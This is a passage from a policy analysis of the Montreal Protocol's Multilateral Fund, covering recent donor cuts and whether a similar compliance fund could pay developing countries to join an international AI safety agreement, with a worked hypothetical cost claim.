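The first evidence that donors are retreating is that new money fell by 32 per cent just as two sets of deadlines approached. Other aid was falling faster. *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026) found that public pledges to help developing countries deal with climate change had dropped by more than 70 per cent in 2026. The Fund looks relatively protected by comparison, but the cut is consistent with treasuries looking for savings wherever they can find them.

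The other reading is that donors declined to add to cash that the Fund could not spend. New Zealand complained in July that overestimates had produced a large rollover, and Australia and the United States said the last budget had far exceeded what Article 5 countries needed. The figures partly support them. If the whole $335 million was left over from the $965 million budget, the Fund will have used about $630 million in 2024 to 2026, and $695 million would let it spend 10 per cent more. The Ozone Secretariat also reports that first-stage HFC plans in 91 countries had cost $174.5 million in total, and that Article 5 countries' production and consumption of HFCs began to fall in 2023.

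The unspent balance explains only part of the low budget, because donors also reduced their new contributions. Had they kept these at $525.6 million and added the same $335 million, the budget would have been about $861 million, still only 70 per cent of the Panel's lowest estimate. The reduction would be justified if that estimate was far too high, but the Panel's own recalculation did not show that it was. If the lowest estimate overstates spending by as much as the 2024 to 2026 budget did, the corrected figure would be about $800 million, more than $100 million above what the parties agreed. This is a crude test, but it suggests that the donors had a good argument for a budget below the Panel's range and a weaker one for going as low as $695 million.

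Slow spending also does not prove that countries need little money. Funds can go unspent because a government has not ratified the amendment, or because a small ozone office takes years to prepare a plan, but those countries will still face their deadlines.

The United States pressed hardest in public for a lower estimate. In July its delegates said the Panel was "costing out scenarios that are maximalist" and suggested estimating HFC costs from those of the HCFC phase-out. But the United States has not left the Fund. The Ozone Secretariat lists it among the donor members selected for the Executive Committee, with Andrew Clark, an American, as chair. A government planning to abandon the Fund would have little reason to chair its Committee, although a seat there does not oblige Congress to pay on time.

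### Planning around a three-year promise

For a developing country that joined in the early 1990s, the promise of funding proved fairly reliable. The country could not know the next budget in advance, but for three decades every funding round ended in an agreement, with at least $400 million in new contributions. It could not, however, hold donors to an independent estimate of need. A clause in Article 5 temporarily protects a government whose money has not arrived, but it gives no one the power to raise the budget.

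The $335 million in savings that partly offset the 2026 cut can be spent only once. If the Fund uses it all by the end of 2029, donors will have to raise new contributions by 93 per cent just to keep the next budget at $695 million. The Panel estimates that the Fund will need more than that for 2030 to 2032, between $1.1 billion and $1.3 billion, and work that the Fund cannot afford before 2030 may add to this. Most Article 5 countries have accepted HFC limits that tighten until 2045, and donors have five more budgets to agree on before then.

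## Could a similar fund bring developing countries into an AI agreement?

A fund like the Multilateral Fund could probably pay developing countries for the administrative side of an AI agreement, such as regulators, testing and secure computing. Compensating a country for AI it agrees not to build would be difficult, because nobody can say what that AI would have been worth. No such fund existed in late 2026. The nearest official proposal, a UN fund for AI, would not require recipients to accept any safety rules.

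### What AI writers take from the ozone treaty

Papers on AI governance cite the Montreal Protocol more often than its Fund, and the three discussed here draw lessons from the treaty that don't depend on who paid for compliance. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal to confine the most advanced AI development to one international body, uses the treaty as evidence that the world can switch to a safer technology and that every country can ratify the same agreement. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites it as an example of governments dealing with harm to people who neither made nor used the product. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses its exit clause, which lets a member leave after four years and which no member has used.

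In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) write that the Montreal Protocol's technology transfer and financial assistance made cooperation attractive. They also list the existence of alternative technologies among the conditions for cooperation. They mention financial assistance in general but do not name the Multilateral Fund.

*From Particles to Policy* (2026) mentions the Fund by name, but its subject is cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. According to the paper, the Fund made compliance affordable, trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join, and the treaty depended on quantities that governments could measure directly.

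Writers on AI tend to cite nuclear power as a precedent for rewarding countries that join an agreement. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggest making access to AI's benefits conditional on joining international safety agreements. Their example is Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology while trying to keep them from building weapons. In the AI version, the United States could propose an alliance whose members commit to safe development and keep high-risk models away from non-members. In return, members might receive computing power, access to AI systems or a share of the profits. ICT4Peace (2026) also cites the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which paired restrictions with a promise to share peaceful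 technology.

The idea is older than either report. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested, as one of its more speculative options, a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would offer safe AI technology to countries that accepted stricter regulation or limits on military AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar offer in a draft treaty to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The treaty could give members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses and impose sanctions on countries that don't join. The Montreal parties similarly combined the Fund with trade measures.

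Under the nuclear model, countries join in return for technology and then depend on their suppliers to keep providing it. The ozone model instead covers their costs, so they depend on donors only until the money arrives.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a discussion paper by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, proposes a general treaty covering benefit sharing, risk reduction and legitimate decision-making, with safety obligations in a separate protocol. Governments built the ozone regime in the same order, with a general convention in 1985 and binding limits two years later. The similar legal structure does not settle who would pay a poor country's costs under the safety protocol.

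### The UN's proposed fund

The proposed fund with official backing comes from development policy rather than safety policy. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI recommended that governments and companies create a global fund to give developing countries models, computing power and training, according to *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech* (2024). The Secretary-General, António Guterres, set out the details in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025).

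The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and focus on the countries with the least AI capacity. It would pay for a minimum of skills, computing, data and models, and for a national AI strategy, which 84 per cent of the least developed countries lacked in 2024. Governments and philanthropies would contribute voluntarily. Technology platforms might also donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of their transactions. At the higher rate, $2 trillion in transactions would raise $1 billion.

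Grants could depend on whether a country reaches milestones in building its AI capacity, but not on whether it accepts limits on AI. The report uses health funds as its models, chiefly the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies, recipient representatives and others would guide the spending.

Under the ozone treaty, donors have a legal duty to pay, and recipients get the money because they have accepted limits. The UN's plan doesn't require donors to pay or recipients to accept limits. The plan would probably do more for the poorest countries than a compliance fund could, because it pays for what they lack rather than for what they have to change. It could also give countries less reason to join a later agreement with a compliance fund, since they could already get computing and training without signing.

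The plan was still short of money in November 2026. At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies provide basic computing power through shared regional pools of chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres asked governments to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year. He leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so the fund will soon lose its most prominent advocate.

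Two days after the summit, a UN committee voted on a Russian draft resolution about the UN's role in AI. It passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the resources poorer countries needed to participate meaningfully in the next round of UN talks on AI.

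| Proposal | What it would provide | Who would pay | Must recipients accept safety rules? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional benefit-sharing (Dennis and colleagues) | Computing, access to AI systems, or money | Frontier AI states and companies | Yes, in the version that rewards joining | Research proposal |
| Treaty to halt superintelligence (Scher and colleagues) | AI infrastructure for permitted uses | Presumably the coalition led by the United States and China | Yes | Draft by researchers |
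| Framework convention (Cass-Beggs and colleagues) | Wider access to AI and its public benefits | Presumably member governments | A separate protocol would set the rules | Discussion paper |
| Global Fund for AI (United Nations) | Skills, computing, data, models and strategies | Voluntary donors | No | Appeals for investment |

### A compliance fund for AI

The closest AI equivalent of the Multilateral Fund would pay a country the extra cost of obeying specific rules. An agreement might, for example, adopt the limits that Scher and colleagues propose for training AI models, based on the number of calculations, or operations, the chips perform. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs alone. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations,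 four times the limit.

A developing country that joined would write these rules into law, appoint a regulator and let inspectors monitor its large groups of AI chips. It would then submit a plan comparing its costs under the rules with its costs without them. A committee with equal seats for donors and recipients would approve funding for the difference and pay it in instalments, each after an independent check.

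Operations would be the unit of measurement, as tonnes are in the ozone treaty, but a less reliable one. A tonne of a given CFC does the same damage whenever a factory makes it, but better algorithms and data produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. The parties might therefore have to keep lowering the limit.

### An illustration: one country's claim

A hypothetical middle-income country has a small AI industry. Its government has planned an ordinary data centre, and a local company has booked computing time to train a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which the agreement forbids. The country's costs are invented, except the evaluation budget, which matches the $10 million that Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, gives for an AI safety institute. The example treats that as an annual sum.

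| Cost over three years | Calculation | Amount | Can the fund check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | ($4m − $1m the country would have spent anyway) × 3 | $9m | Yes, from budgets and payrolls |
| Testing AI systems | $10m × 3 | $30m | Yes, from budgets and published results |
| Secure data centre | $45m − $30m for the ordinary one | $15m | Partly, if the parties agree on what "secure" requires |
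| Cancelled training run | Penalty in the company's contract | $4m | Yes, from the contract and invoice |
| **Measurable total** | sum of the four lines above | **$58m** | |
| Profit lost on the cancelled model, low guess | 1% chance of success × $2bn | $20m | No |
| Profit lost on the cancelled model, high guess | 10% chance of success × $5bn | $500m | No |

The country's full claim could therefore be $78 million or $558 million, depending almost entirely on guesses about a model that will never exist, and an auditor would have no way to tell which figure was right. The government could also inflate the data centre part of the claim by understating the cost of its original plan.

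The Multilateral Fund sometimes agreed on a price for giving up an industry, as with CFC production in China and India. The parties to an AI agreement could bargain over a lump sum in the same way. But unlike the CFC factories, a country's future AI industry has no known output or customers, so the sum would mostly reflect how badly the donors wanted the country to join. Governments would also have a reason to announce ambitious AI projects just before the talks.

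A workable fund would probably pay the $58 million but not the lost profit. That would be fair to a country where nobody was about to train such a model. But for a country with serious AI ambitions, such as India, the fund might cover only the paperwork and not the lost profit, which would be its main sacrifice.

The total cost depends on how many countries use shared services. If all 144 countries that have received Montreal projects claimed $58 million each, the fund would need about $8.4 billion for three years, twelve times the Multilateral Fund's new budget. If 20 countries received the full amount and the other 124 used regional services at $3 million per country, the total would be about $1.5 billion, which is within the range the UN has proposed for its own fund. The $1.5 billion excludes any central body to enforce the standards. Lawfare expects such a body to cost roughly $50 million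 to $500 million and to deal with many more developers than nuclear inspectors do.

### Would developing countries want the offer?

A factory that gave up CFCs could still make refrigerators with substitute chemicals. There is no accepted substitute for the AI systems that an agreement would restrict, because experts disagree about which advanced systems are safe. This weakens the comparison most for countries that want to build frontier AI themselves, since access to someone else's model would not let them do that.

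But most countries want AI for ordinary purposes, for which existing systems may be a good enough substitute. Scher and colleagues would allow the continued use of current AI, and *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* would not restrict specialised tools such as those for medical imaging. The UN's scientific panel on AI has found documented benefits from task-specific systems in health and agriculture, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. The substitutes used under the ozone treaty were also imperfect, and the parties later had to restrict some of them.

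The panel also found that people can bypass AI safety protections more easily in some less widely used languages. A model that passes tests in English may therefore not be a safe substitute in Zambia or Nepal. A compliance fund could sensibly pay for local testing, which would also benefit the donors.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download for free and run on their own computers, weaken the offer further. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). A government has little reason to accept inspections in return for access to a model when a similar one will be free a few months later. CFC producers inside the treaty could stop exporting to countries outside it, but nobody can recall a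 model that people have already downloaded.

The means to use these models remain valuable. Dennis and colleagues point out that about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and that running models at scale is expensive. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model through its developer's paid service cost about $18 a month, or 17 per cent of monthly output per person in Ethiopia. Prices have been falling, so this gap in affordability may shrink. A fund would still have something to trade if it offered chips, electricity and trained staff, but access to a chatbot alone would not be enough.

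### Who could hold out, and who would pay?

China and India could have undone other countries' cuts in CFCs by building more CFC factories. Few developing countries have comparable power over AI. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other state through its influence, and to use sanctions if needed. If they are right, the leading powers could get most countries to sign without paying them much.

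The same paper also gives the best reason to pay developing countries to join. It argues that a halt must cover every country, because an agreement between the United States and China alone would probably gain only a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Even a country with no AI companies could matter if it had cheap electricity and agreed to host someone else's chips. Inspectors would need its cooperation, and governments that joined only under threat might not look very hard for hidden data centres.

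However, some of the countries most likely to stay out of an agreement are not poor. Dennis and colleagues name France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as countries with companies pursuing frontier AI. A fund for developing countries would give them no reason to join. It would be most useful for countries such as India, which has a low income per person and a large technology industry.

China's position has also reversed since 1990, when it bargained for money as a developing country. In an AI agreement, it would be one of the two states with the most to restrict and the most to share. If China and the United States each paid about a fifth of a $1.5 billion fund, each would owe around $300 million over three years. Neither would struggle to pay that, but they may prefer to spend the money on winning partners of their own. China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization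 in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). The United States pledged $100 million through a separate partnership in 2024.

The American government also objects in principle. In September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The same article describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, so the two can cooperate when the subject is limited. A possible compromise is to copy the ozone treaty's rule that lets donors deliver up to a fifth of their contributions through projects in countries they choose. The two countries could then compete for goodwill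 with part of the money and pool the rest.

Donors might prefer not to pay from their national budgets. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes auctioning permits and spending some of the revenue on audits and testing in countries that lack them. This would protect the fund from aid cuts like those of the past year, but its income would depend on how many permits AI companies wanted to buy. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests creating AI development funds through existing institutions (the UN, the World Bank and regional banks) and cites the Global Environment Facility as a precedent. Donors have more power in the World Bank and the Facility than in the Multilateral Fund.

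### Misuse and coercion

A country can do little harm with equipment for CFC-free refrigerators. Dennis and colleagues warn that governments could use advanced AI for intrusive surveillance, and that wider access could help someone develop a biological weapon. A fund that distributed powerful models to make the world safer might therefore make it more dangerous.

Much of what a compliance fund would buy carries little of this risk. Paying inspectors, for example, doesn't help anyone build a weapon. Computing power is riskier, but the companies that run shared data centres could check what kind of work users are doing. Developers could also offer models through an online service, which lets them limit changes to the model and cut off people who abuse it.

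The power to cut off a criminal's access to AI could also be used against a government, and Dennis and colleagues describe two ways in which frontier AI states could exploit it. They could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to lift the restrictions in return for obedience. Or they could share AI generously, wait until hospitals and ministries depended on it, and threaten to withdraw it. Developing countries already have reason to be suspicious. The South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) argues that current AI governance marginalises many of their priorities, and a UN review cited by Dennis and colleagues found that 118 countries took part in none of seven major initiatives outside the UN.

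Rules like the Multilateral Fund's would give recipients some protection. Equal voting would stop donors from adding new conditions on their own, and a clause like the one in Article 5 would let a recipient complain formally if support did not arrive. The draft by Scher and colleagues instead gives control to a council that starts with only the United States and China. That may make decisions faster, but a smaller country would have little protection if the two agreed at its expense.

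Equal votes on the fund's committee would protect developing countries' grants better than their access to AI technology. The committee could refuse to cancel a payment, but it couldn't make a private company keep selling access to its model or stop a government from tightening export controls. China and India ran into the same problem in 1990, when they asked for technology that private companies owned. A cautious government would therefore ask for as much as possible in money, local staff and computers within its borders, and treat access to foreign models as something it might lose.
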